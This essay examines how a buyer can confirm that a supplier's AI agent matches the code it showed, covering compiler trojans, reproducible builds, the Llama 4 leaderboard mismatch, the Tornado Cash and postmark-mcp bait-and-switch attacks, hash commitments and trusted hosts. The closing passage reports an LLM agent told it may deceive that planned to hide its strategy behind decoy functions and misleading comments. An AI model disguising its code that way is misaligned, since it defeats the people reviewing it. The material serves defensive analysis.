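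The buyer can look for gaps by running the package on a computer with no network connection and no added files. If the program stops because a file is missing, the buyer knows what to ask for. If it continues with a default value, the buyer has to search the code for every place where it loads something from outside the package. Even then, the buyer learns only that a prompt exists, not what the live prompt contains. A full record of what the model received in a real interaction would show the live prompt, provided the supplier did not edit the record.

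### Source code and the program built from it

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable file of machine instructions, also called a binary. A supplier can show genuine source code but run a binary that it built from something else. The buyer reads the source, finds it fair, perhaps compiles and simulates it, and wrongly concludes that the supplier's binary does the same. Reading the source can't reveal the difference. Russ Cox's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) is about an old and famous example of this problem. Cox observes that almost no one checks whether the binaries people download match the published source, even for open-source systems such as Linux.

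In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a binary can differ from its source even when the owner honestly compiles the source it shows. His argument has three parts.

- A program can contain and reproduce its own text, which is also how Howard's MIRROR recognises a copy of itself.
- A compiler is usually compiled by an earlier version of itself, so its binary can hold knowledge that its source has lost. Thompson's harmless example was the symbol for a vertical tab. A programmer must tell the compiler once that the symbol stands for character number 11. After that, the source can simply define the symbol as itself, and the number survives only in the binary.
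- Someone could use the same mechanism to hide a change. The altered compiler recognises the program that checks passwords at login and adds a second password to it. It also recognises the compiler's own source and adds both alterations to the new compiler. The culprit can then restore the clean source, and every later compiler built from it still carries the change.

Anyone who reads the source of the login program and the compiler finds nothing wrong with either. Thompson opened the lecture by suggesting that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting any claim about the program.

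According to thaliaarchi's notes, *Trusting Trust*, Thompson confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally, and colleagues in another department noticed it because a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. McIlroy (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, remarks that such a change can be found by looking for it, but that it was impressive that these colleagues noticed it without looking.

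Diverse double-compiling is one way to check whether a compiler has been altered. The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine instructions will differ. The investigator then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the second result should be identical to the binary that the suspect compiler produces from its own source. The test misses an alteration only if the unrelated compiler has been altered in a corresponding way.

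A supplier who wants to cheat a buyer has little need for a compromised compiler, since it can run a different binary. Thompson's argument matters more for an honest supplier, whose tools may have changed its agent without its knowledge.

### Rebuilding the program

A reproducible build is the standard way to check that a binary came from the source its owner published. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. The check has four steps:

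1. The supplier publishes the source code and an exact list of the compiler, libraries, versions and options that it used.
2. The supplier builds the binary and publishes its hash.
3. Someone independent builds the same source with the same tools on another machine.
4. That person compares the two hashes. If they are identical, so are the two binaries, byte for byte.

If the supplier built its binary from altered source, the independent builder will see that the hashes differ. But hashes can also differ for innocent reasons. Many builds write the current time into the binary, so two builds a minute apart have different hashes. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) lists non-deterministic compilers, undisclosed patches and small differences between environments among the causes of failure. An identical hash is therefore strong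 evidence that the source is genuine, but a different one is weak evidence of fraud unless the supplier's builds are normally reproducible. The checker also needs the full set of build tools and about as much computing power as the original build.

Matching hashes do not rule out Thompson's compiler attack. If the supplier and the checker both use the altered compiler, they will produce the same altered binary, and the hashes will match. The compiler needs its own check, such as diverse double-compiling.

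For a language-model agent, a reproducible build covers only the ordinary software around the model. The weights come from training, which can be very expensive to repeat and may not produce exactly the same numbers twice, because the order of arithmetic operations can vary slightly. The supplier therefore has to hand over the weights as a file. The buyer can confirm that the deployed weights match by comparing the hashes of the two files, without knowing how the weights were produced. Even if the weights contain some unwelcome behaviour, the buyer is at least simulating the same weights that will be deployed.

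### Proving the compilation

Ron and Monperrus propose a way to check the link between source and binary without rebuilding anything. They run the compiler inside a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, a simulated processor that produces a mathematical proof that it executed a program correctly. The machine records every instruction, register update and memory access, and turns the record into a system of polynomial equations and constraints. A valid proof shows that some execution satisfies all of them and agrees with the stated input and output. (The "zero-knowledge" property, which keeps the details of the computation secret, is optional here, because the checker already has the source.)

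The supplier and the buyer agree on a compiler binary and record its hash. The supplier then compiles the source inside the virtual machine and obtains a receipt containing the proof, the hash of the source, and the compiled output. The buyer hashes the source it was shown, compares the result with the hash in the receipt, and checks the proof against the agreed compiler's hash.

They tested a prototype called CosmicTurtle with ChibiCC, a small C compiler written for teaching. It handled 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from two widely used cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and libsodium. When they altered the compiler, the source or the output, or reused an old receipt for a different file, the check failed every time. These are the median costs per file:

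| | Random programs (200) | OpenSSL files (31) | libsodium files (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source size | 2.37 KB | 1.85 KB | 1.21 KB |
| Ordinary compilation | 0.0092 s | 0.0021 s | 0.0023 s |
| Compilation with proof | 78.91 s | 80.55 s | 82.28 s |
| Checking the proof | 49.88 s | 48.64 s | 48.81 s |
| Receipt size | 2.79 MB | 0.52 MB | 0.52 MB |

Producing a proof takes about 8,600 times as long as ordinary compilation for the random programs and more than 35,000 times as long for the library files. Ron and Monperrus reply that the supplier has to produce the proof only once per build, and many people can then check it. But each check takes about 50 seconds, while recompiling the typical file would take less than a hundredth of a second.

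Checking time grows slowly with program size, so the method could save a buyer time on a build that takes a minute or more, but producing the proof would then be the obstacle. The longest ordinary compilation in the tests took 0.0665 seconds and the longest proof took 979 seconds, nearly 15,000 times as long. At that ratio, proving a one-minute build would take about ten days on the same machine. For now, the method's advantage is that the buyer doesn't have to reconstruct the supplier's build environment. The tests show little about how useful that is, because the researchers chose ChibiCC partly for having so few dependencies. They also picked library files by hand to avoid features ChibiCC cannot compile.

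The proof also depends on the compiler the two sides agreed on. They can each build it from source and compare the results, or the buyer can accept a binary from the supplier. Ron and Monperrus consider the second option more practical because it avoids asking endlessly who compiled the compiler. But a buyer who accepts a compiler like Thompson's will receive a valid proof that it produced the altered output. The proof also doesn't cover the last steps to a finished executable, because the prototype outputs assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions.

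### Another model under the same name

Many agents send requests to a model that another company hosts, and identify that model only by name. The host might serve a smaller model under that name, or an altered version of the right one. A buyer who tests the agent with the official version would then wrongly assume that the live agent is as capable and bargains in the same way. The agent's owner may make the same mistake.

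Some alterations are routine. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised that the language model Scout fits on a single graphics processor with "Int4 quantization", which rounds the weights so that each takes up only four bits. This rounding can change the model's answers. A host that runs Scout this way is following the developer's suggestion, but its model differs from one with unrounded weights. When the weights are public, the buyer can run them with the stated settings and compare the answers with the host's, though telling two similar models apart takes statistical tests. The buyer has no independent copy to compare against if the weights are secret.

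The same announcement led to the best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one. On April 5, 2025, Meta released Scout and a larger model, Maverick, for anyone to download. It also reported that Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website (now called Arena) where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), this put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

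Meta had earned the score with "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a variant that it had optimised for conversation and did not release. Users soon noticed that the public model behaved very differently. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that the difference remained even when people used Meta's recommended system prompt, so a missing prompt was not the cause. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental variant's answers as consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

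The voters on LMArena saw answers, not code, but developers who chose Maverick for its score made the same mistake as a buyer who simulates the wrong program. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." People discovered the mismatch quickly because Meta had mentioned it and anyone could download the released weights. If Meta had offered the model only through its own servers, LMArena could still have compared the two models' answers, but nobody outside Meta could have checked which weights produced either set.

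### Falsehood, error or incomplete disclosure

A mismatch misleads the simulator in the same way whatever its cause, but the cause affects what the simulator should do next. In the Maverick case, people gave several explanations for the mismatch.

On the public record, the case looks most like incomplete disclosure. Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", so it did not claim that the released model had earned it. But the phrase was easy to miss, and Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that many users took the variant for the public release. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A Meta spokesperson replied that the company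 experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality that people were seeing to errors in how companies hosting Llama 4 had implemented it, which he said they needed several days to fix. He denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Faulty implementations could explain why the released model performed better with one host than with another, but they can't explain the whole gap between the released model and the leaderboard variant, because Meta itself described the variant as a different version.

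Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account suggests intent. His seniority makes it significant, although he was leaving the company and was highly critical of its AI operation.

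In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) warned that nothing guaranteed that a model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. They also counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena disputed much of the paper, including its estimate of how far a company can raise its score by testing many variants and publishing the best, but its reply did not contest the warning about mismatches. Testing many variants does not cause a mismatch if the company releases the one whose score it publishes.

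A single mismatch rarely shows whether the owner made a mistake or falsified its code, but a series of them may. An owner who loads the wrong file by accident is about as likely to show a worse agent than the deployed one as a better one, while an owner who falsifies its code will nearly always show a better one. Penalties like those that would deter Bobble work against falsification, but they do less about errors that an owner doesn't know it has made. Those errors call for automatic checks such as reproducible builds.

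Incomplete disclosure is harder to penalise because the owner may have said nothing false. A simulator can change that by requiring an explicit statement, as Arena now does. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company seeking a ranking shortly before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. A company that did what Meta did would now have to make a false statement or give up the early ranking. But the policy includes no method for detecting a difference, and it lets companies choose a system prompt for publicly released models, so voters could judge the released weights under a prompt that customers never get. Another version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven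 AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the rule about identical models but omits the sentence about prompts.

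## What happens when code changes after it has been shared?

Arena requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release, but the company can confirm this truthfully and then change the model a week later. A hash comparison or an independent rebuild can likewise establish only which program the supplier had when the buyer checked, not which program will make the deal.

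Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In the standard example, a program confirms that a user may open a file, but an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it, so the program opens a file it never checked. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for similar gaps in language-model agents, which often read something in one step and act on it in a later one. They judged that 56 of 66 realistic tasks, in areas such as banking, travel and office work, could go wrong if something changed between the steps. In those tasks the agent does the checking and its surroundings change, whereas when a buyer simulates a supplier's agent, the buyer does the checking and the agent may change.

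### Which changes break the match

A change that cannot affect the agent's actions, such as renaming a log file, means the simulated agent still matches the deployed one. But a buyer who compares hashes of the code will see a difference and have to find out whether it matters.

The simplest change that breaks the match between the simulated and deployed agents is a deliberate switch to an agent that bargains harder. The two sides can agree on a penalty for this, but an honest supplier doesn't need to be allowed to make the switch.

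Routine updates are hard to rule out, because an agent that is never updated keeps its known faults. The supplier and buyer could agree in advance that the supplier may patch its web server at any time but must give notice before changing the weights, the prompt or the tools. The buyer would then need a new simulation only after a change that requires notice.

The agent can also change while the supplier's files stay the same. If it calls a model or tool that another company runs, that company can alter the agent's behaviour without telling the supplier. The contract can list the permitted outside services and specify a fixed version where the provider offers one.

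Memory can change how an agent behaves even if nobody updates its code. Suppose the buyer simulates the supplier's agent with an empty memory, but the deployed agent has learned from earlier deals that this buyer always gives in at 60. To avoid this mismatch, the supplier could share the memory along with the code, or agree to start each negotiation with an empty one. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) analyse games in which players can commit to forgetting, and show that this can make new deals possible. They also note that a computer agent could keep a hidden copy of the memory it was supposed to delete, and suggest using special hardware to enforce the deletion.

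Some agents rewrite their own prompts or code. In practice, such an agent becomes different from the buyer's copy after deployment because it receives inputs that the copy does not. The code the buyer was shown includes the instructions for rewriting, so running it on the same inputs would produce the same rewritten agent. The parties can agree on which parts the agent may rewrite, but the agent must not be able to change whatever enforces that limit.

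### The Tornado Cash attack

Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes its users' funds to make them harder to trace. Holders of its TORN tokens vote on changes to it. Each proposal points to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and carries out the change if the vote succeeds.

On 20 May 2023, Tornado Cash voters approved a proposal that closely resembled an earlier one they had accepted. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations like Tornado Cash, the new program also contained a function for deleting itself. After the vote, the attacker deleted the program and replaced it with different code. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that the attacker gained 1.2 million votes this way and took 483,000 TORN. There were only about 700,000 legitimate votes, so the attacker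 controlled every decision. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* called it a bait and switch because the code that ran was not the code token holders had voted for.

The attacker then proposed to hand control back, and the proposal passed on 26 May. Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker had taken more than $1 million by then.

The code changed after it was approved, but a more careful check before the vote could have prevented this. The approved program was genuine, and anyone could have seen that it was able to delete itself, but the voters relied on its resemblance to an earlier proposal. A check of an agent should therefore cover who can replace it later as well as what it does now.

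Attacks of this kind seem to be rare. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) classifies 13 attacks or attempted attacks on similar organisations, and Tornado Cash is the only one where changeable code was the problem. In eight of the others, the proposal had no description of what its code would do. The same study examined the programs that about 120,000 proposals would call and found none that its owner could replace this way. Most attackers had an easier method, because voters often approved code they hadn't understood.

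### Agent tools that change after approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language-model agents to outside tools. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and each tool's description goes into the model's context. The description therefore works much like part of the agent's prompt, and whoever maintains the server can rewrite it. *ETDI* (2025) points out that the software connecting an agent to a server typically doesn't recheck a tool's full definition each time the agent uses it. This means a provider can get a harmless tool approved and change it later, and *MCP-38* (2026) adds that users get no alert when this happens.

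In a confirmed case that came to light in September 2025, a package called "postmark-mcp" posed as a product of the email company Postmark. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server in version 1.0.16. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported 1,500 downloads a week. A user who had reviewed any of the first 15 versions would probably have found nothing wrong.

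Changes are common, although few are known to be harmful. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the official public registry. Among the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination had changed while every identifier stayed the same. That figure includes any rewording of a short description, so it overstates the danger. The 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan assumes most were ordinary migrations, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

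These figures probably understate how much the tools themselves change, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools directly and found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

A version number doesn't solve the problem either. *ProbeID* (2026) describes sending the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. In every test from day 22 on, the same seven tools behaved differently than on the first day, although each server still reported its original version. The study didn't establish whether these changes were attacks or legitimate updates. Ten tools appeared to have changed by the end, but three of those differences came from the researchers' own test setup, so a buyer who repeats a test and gets a new result should also check whether the test caused it.

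### How long does a check remain reliable?

Suppose harmful changes arrive at random, with a 2% chance each day (an invented rate), and Alice confirmed today that Bobble's assistant is honest and matches the code she simulated. The probability that no harmful change has arrived after t days is 0.98^t. In the trust game, she earns 25 from an honest assistant and loses 100 to one that has turned harmful. Suppose also that she can repeat the match check just before the deal, at a cost of 5, and walk out if it fails.

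| Age of the check (days) | Probability that it still holds | Alice's payoff if she relies on it | Her payoff if she checks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 22.5 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 8.5 | 16.7 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| 14 | 0.75 | −5.8 | 13.8 |

The probability falls below 0.8 just after day 11. Alice should then stop trusting the old check, because she loses money on average once the chance of theft exceeds 1/5. But she should repeat the check much sooner, after about two and a half days, when the chance of a harmful change exceeds 5% and checking again becomes worth its cost of 5.

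Compounding a daily rate of change from a whole population of agents can overestimate how many of them will change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries changed. Compounding that rate predicts that 35.8% of entries would have changed after 30 days, but only 11.9% had, because the same servers changed repeatedly. Three-quarters of the entries never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

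Compounding an average daily rate of change can greatly overstate how many agents have changed. If one agent in ten has a 20% chance of changing each day and the other nine never change, the average rate starts at 2% a day. After 30 days, at most 10% of the agents have changed, but compounding the 2% rate predicts 45%. A buyer should instead estimate the rate from the particular supplier's record, if there is one. Buyers should be more cautious about new registry entries, because Bharti found that servers changed several times more often in their first week than in their tenth. Bharti measured changes to registry entries, not to the tools' behaviour, so the exact figures don't apply to deployed agents.

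The calculation also doesn't apply to a supplier who chooses when to cheat. That supplier will wait until the check finishes and swap the agent a minute later, so a minute-old check is no more useful to Alice than a week-old one.

### Fixing the version

The most direct remedy is to stop the agent from changing. The parties agree on a particular version and identify it by its hash, since an owner can reuse a version number for different code. Fixing the version prevents both deliberate replacement and unwanted updates, provided the deployed agent really cannot change. In the Tornado Cash attack, nobody could alter the program that held most users' deposits, so even an attacker who controlled every vote could not take them.

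A buyer can keep any software it runs itself on a fixed version. A user who had stayed on version 1.0.15 of the fake Postmark package would have avoided the harmful update. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the buyer can detect changes to its description by checking it against a recorded hash, but the server's operator can still change the tool's code.

Code that can't be changed also keeps its faults. *EIP-6780*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, lets a contract delete itself only in the transaction that created it. The rule took effect with the Dencun upgrade, according to *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you* (2024). It blocks the kind of replacement used against Tornado Cash, although its stated purpose was to simplify how Ethereum stores data. One objection in the online discussion of *EIP-6780* was that some developers had relied on being able to replace their contracts,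 and that making them permanent could lock up the assets inside. An owner who agrees to a version that can't be changed should therefore also agree on what happens when someone finds a serious fault in it.

### Checking again at the moment of action

Repeating the check just before the deal leaves less time for the code to change. Lilienthal and Hong tried this on agents running GPT-4o by merging pairs of vulnerable steps into one operation, which cut the average time between the two steps from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Their automatic detector found only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agents' own plans.

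At 2% a day, the chance of a random change within 1.77 seconds is less than one in a million, so the merging makes almost no difference to accidents. It matters against someone who is watching for the right moment. Even 0.08 seconds could be enough for such a person, and the only complete protection is to make the check and the action a single step that nobody can interrupt. The buyer's own system should therefore accept an offer only if the check succeeds as part of the same operation. Otherwise, a new check only reveals that the agent has changed, and the buyer must still have time to withdraw.

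### Delaying updates

A delay rule requires the owner to announce a change and wait before it takes effect. The wait gives the other side time to simulate the new version or leave, though it doesn't prevent the change. One smaller Tornado Cash pool, Nova, held about 500 ether (about $900,000) in a program that the attacker could change by vote. Blockworks reported that any such change had to wait seven days, which gave users time to withdraw their money.

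People cannot always withdraw before a change takes effect. In July 2024, someone proposed that Compound, a lending service with a similar voting system, transfer 499,000 of its tokens to a contract outside the community's control. The proposal passed, and *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that nobody had the power to veto it, so the community had to negotiate a compromise to have it cancelled. A later proposal sought to appoint someone who could cancel malicious proposals during the delay before they took effect. A delay therefore protects people only if they can withdraw or if someone can stop the change, but anyone with a veto could also block legitimate updates.

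The code must also stay unchanged while it waits to run. In the Tornado Cash attack, the attacker switched the code between the vote and the execution. A longer wait without freezing the program would have given the attacker more time.

### Public logs and expiring approvals

An append-only log is a public list whose entries nobody can change or remove once the owner has added them. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. If a supplier has to log each version before deploying it, the buyer can see when the agent changed and can later prove which version the supplier had declared. The log's operator might still show different histories to different people, so several independent parties should keep copies and compare them.

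Such a log reveals changes but doesn't prevent them. Every step of the Tornado Cash attack was recorded on a public blockchain, which is itself an append-only log, and the attacker still took the money. A log also contains only what people enter in it, so a supplier could secretly run an unlogged version. The buyer therefore needs separate evidence that the deployed agent is the logged one.

An expiring approval limits how long anyone can rely on an old check, but it's a crude measure because it ignores whether anything has changed. Bharti compared expiry dates with hash comparison in a scanner that judges MCP servers by their descriptions. Of 18,543 live judgements, 747 referred to a description that was no longer published, and only 13 of those had passed their expiry date. Comparing hashes would have caught the other 734 as well. About half of the 747 had been out of date from the start,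 because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. These figures come from a single scanner, run by Bharti, and outsiders can't recompute them.

Comparing hashes would also require fewer new reviews. Bharti estimates about 39 a day for the whole registry, against about 2,700 if every approval expired after a week. But an expiry date forces a new test even when no hash has changed, which would give a buyer a chance to notice a tool like the seven in *ProbeID*, whose recorded versions stayed the same. It makes sense to use both, running the hash comparison constantly and setting the expiry date by how often unseen changes occur.

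### Committing to a rule for change

A fixed program is a poor fit for an agent that is supposed to learn. Its owner could instead commit to the way it changes. Schlegel and Sun mention earlier work by Oesterheld and others on commitments to learning algorithms as an extension of Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. Let m₀ be the agent's initial state, x₁, x₂ and so on its experiences, and U the rule by which it learns. Its state after t experiences is

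mₜ = U(mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

A buyer who knows m₀, U, all the experiences and any randomness in the learning can compute the agent's current state and simulate the agent as it now is. The buyer's copy still matches the agent after learning because both change in the same way.

An owner can still manipulate the experiences its agent learns from. Suppose a supplier's negotiating agent starts by demanding 50 out of 100, raises its demand by 1 whenever a buyer accepts, and lowers it by 1 whenever a buyer refuses. The supplier could arrange 20 deals with friendly companies that accept everything, and the agent would then demand 70 from the next real buyer, even though the supplier had followed the rule exactly. To detect this, the buyer would need a reliable record of the earlier deals and some way to tell which of them were real.

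The parties could avoid much of this problem by limiting what the rule can produce. If the program also caps every demand at 55, the buyer knows the worst case without seeing the agent's history. The buyer still has to verify that the supplier runs the program with the cap, but that program can stay fixed while the agent learns. Such a limit is hard to prove from a neural network's weights, so the cap should be in separate, ordinary code that checks each offer before it goes out.

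## What do a published hash and a neutral host guarantee?

A fixed version or a cap on demands helps only if both sides can establish which program they agreed on. They need a *commitment* for that, an act that binds a party to a program or action before the other party decides. Publishing a hash is an easy way to commit to a program without showing it yet.

### Committing to a program with a hash

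Suppose the supplier and the buyer each have an agent, and neither wants to show its code first. The supplier can commit in five steps:

1. It writes a *manifest*, a full list of the parts that determine its agent's behaviour, each identified by its hash. The list covers the program, weights, prompt, settings, tools and stored memory.
2. It adds a long random value.
3. It hashes the manifest and the random value together and publishes the result, typically a string of 64 characters.
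4. Later, it reveals the manifest, the random value and the files.
5. The buyer hashes everything again and compares the results with the manifest and the published hash.

A good commitment is *binding*, which means that the supplier cannot later reveal a different manifest that fits the published hash. Otherwise, the supplier could prepare a fair agent and a harsh one whose manifests have the same hash, and decide later which to reveal. Binding therefore requires a hash function for which nobody can find two files with the same hash. MD5, an older function, is unsuitable because such pairs can be found.

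The commitment should also be *hiding*, meaning the buyer cannot work out the manifest from the published hash. Without the random value, a buyer who suspected the supplier used one of 500 known combinations of model and prompt could hash all 500 and look for a match.

A manifest commits the supplier only to the parts it lists. If the supplier leaves the prompt out of it, the supplier can change the prompt later and still reveal files that match the hash.

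### Why both sides publish before either reveals

Suppose the buyer reveals its program first, and the program accepts any deal that gives the buyer at least 35 out of 100. The supplier can then write an agent that demands 65. If both publish a hash of their programs before either reveals its code, the supplier has to choose its program before seeing the buyer's. The supplier's program may still read the buyer's code during the negotiation and respond to it, but the supplier has to fix the rule for responding in advance. This recreates the simultaneous submission that program equilibrium assumes.

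*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai et al., 2010) gives a small example of the same problem. Two players want an indivisible item. The player who gets it receives a payoff of 3 and the other receives 2, but both receive 0 if both insist or both yield. Each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. The first player gets the item if the numbers match, and the second player gets it otherwise. When both choose at random, each expects 2.5. If the second player could see the first player's number before choosing, he would always pick the other number and get 3.

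Kalai and colleagues note that a large number can replace the envelope. Each player publishes the product of either two or three primes, and in practice only that player knows how many. A hash with a random value can also replace the envelope.

Two loopholes remain. The first player, who wants a match, could publish a copy of the second player's hash, wait for him to reveal his number, and then reveal the same one. To prevent this, each player includes their own name in the text they hash. The second loophole is that whoever reveals last knows the other's number and may refuse to reveal their own. The players should therefore agree beforehand that anyone who doesn't reveal loses a deposit.

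### Programs that refer to each other

The supplier may want its agent to cooperate only with the program the buyer committed to, and the buyer may want the same in return. They can write one program's hash into the other, but they have no realistic chance of finding two programs that each contain the other's hash. Inserting the buyer's hash into the supplier's program changes the supplier's hash, so the buyer has to update its own program. That changes the buyer's hash, so the supplier has to update its program again.

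They can avoid the problem by having each program take the other's code as input when it runs, as MIRROR does. Or they can sign a separate document that lists both hashes and makes the deal valid only between those two programs.

Promises can be circular in the same way. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of selling prices keeps both promises, because each would have to be $50 below the other. If the promise refers to the price printed in the competitor's advertisement, both retailers sell at $450. Kalai and colleagues therefore define a *commitment device* as something that chooses a player's action in response to the other player's device, not to the action that device produces.

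A device can be a program, a contract or a lawyer. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, hire a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or go without. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate.

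Kalai and colleagues prove that voluntary devices of this kind can support any payoffs the players could reach by a joint plan, provided each player gets at least as much as the other could hold them down to. This goes further than Tennenholtz's result because the devices can share a random draw. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is evenly random if either player picks evenly at random and the other doesn't see that number first. In one of their games, if one player fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2 on average. When a shared draw decides who gives way, each player gets 5 on average. With Tennenholtz's programs, which randomise separately, the best equal payoff is 3⅛.

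Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these devices are mathematical constructs, and leave open whether an outside party or the players themselves would build them. Later work, including *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, also treats them as abstract. In practice, somebody has to ensure that the device a player chose is the one that acts.

### An unchanged file may not be the one running

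A published hash fixes the shown program, A, but does not stop Bobble from deploying a different program, A′. Bobble can publish the hash of a cooperative assistant, reveal code that matches it, and still connect A′ to Alice's account. Alice then loses as much as she would have without the hash.

The hash does preserve evidence, but it is useful only after Alice has lost her savings, and only if she or a court obtains the program that took them. Bobble then cannot claim that this program was the one she approved.

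A *host*, a party or system that both sides trust, closes the gap by running the programs in place of their owners. It checks each program against its published hash, gives each program the other's text, runs both and carries out the actions they choose. Since the host runs the same files it showed to the other side, A′ is A and B′ is B, as on Tennenholtz's shared computer.

| Host | Who runs the programs | How the result takes effect | What both sides have to trust |
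|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament referee | One organiser | The organiser records scores or pays prizes | The organiser's honesty and computer |
| Smart contract | Many computers, each repeating the same steps | The contract moves money that it already holds | The contract's code, and whoever decides the order of transactions |
| Joint-simulation device | One trusted party or machine, which also runs simulated copies | The device carries out only the real copies' actions | Everything a referee needs, plus simulations that look exactly like reality |

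With a smart contract, no single operator can secretly run a different program. The parties still have to check that nobody can replace the contract's code, as an attacker did at Tornado Cash. Many computers repeat every step of a contract, so running a large language model this way would be far too expensive. A contract can hold the deposits and compare the hashes while the agents run elsewhere, but then it doesn't control which agents run.

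Any host also needs a time limit and a rule for programs that exceed it, because two programs that each simulate the other before acting would otherwise never finish.

### A tournament between language models

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used a referee-type host, with language models as the owners. Each match lasted ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, each model described a strategy in English and turned it into a Python function, and the two functions then played ten rounds of a game. The experimenters' software ran both functions, so a model could not submit one function and run another.

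Each function received the moves so far, its own text and the opponent's current text, which it could respond to during play. The models could rewrite their functions only between meta-rounds, and the only opponent code they saw was from the previous meta-round. A model could therefore tailor its new function to the opponent's previous one but not to the one it was about to face. Publishing hashes before revealing the code gives the same protection.

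One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model Kimi K2 three objectives. One version was told to maximise its score, another to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third was free to deceive. They ran each pairing ten times.

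All three versions scored best against the cooperative one. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive version did not score much higher than its opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if versions that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The host therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it, as the theory would predict.

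The functions examined their opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. The models could rewrite their functions between meta-rounds, and in the later ones they responded mainly to what had happened earlier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the later strategies, and only 9.9% were classified as independent of the opponent's previous strategy.

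A host also can't make code easy to understand. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and disguise the prediction as a simple rule, using a decoy function and misleading comments. The program it submitted had no decoy or comments, but it still made the prediction, in code with harmless-looking names. Although this was exactly the program that ran, a careless reader could still have misjudged it.

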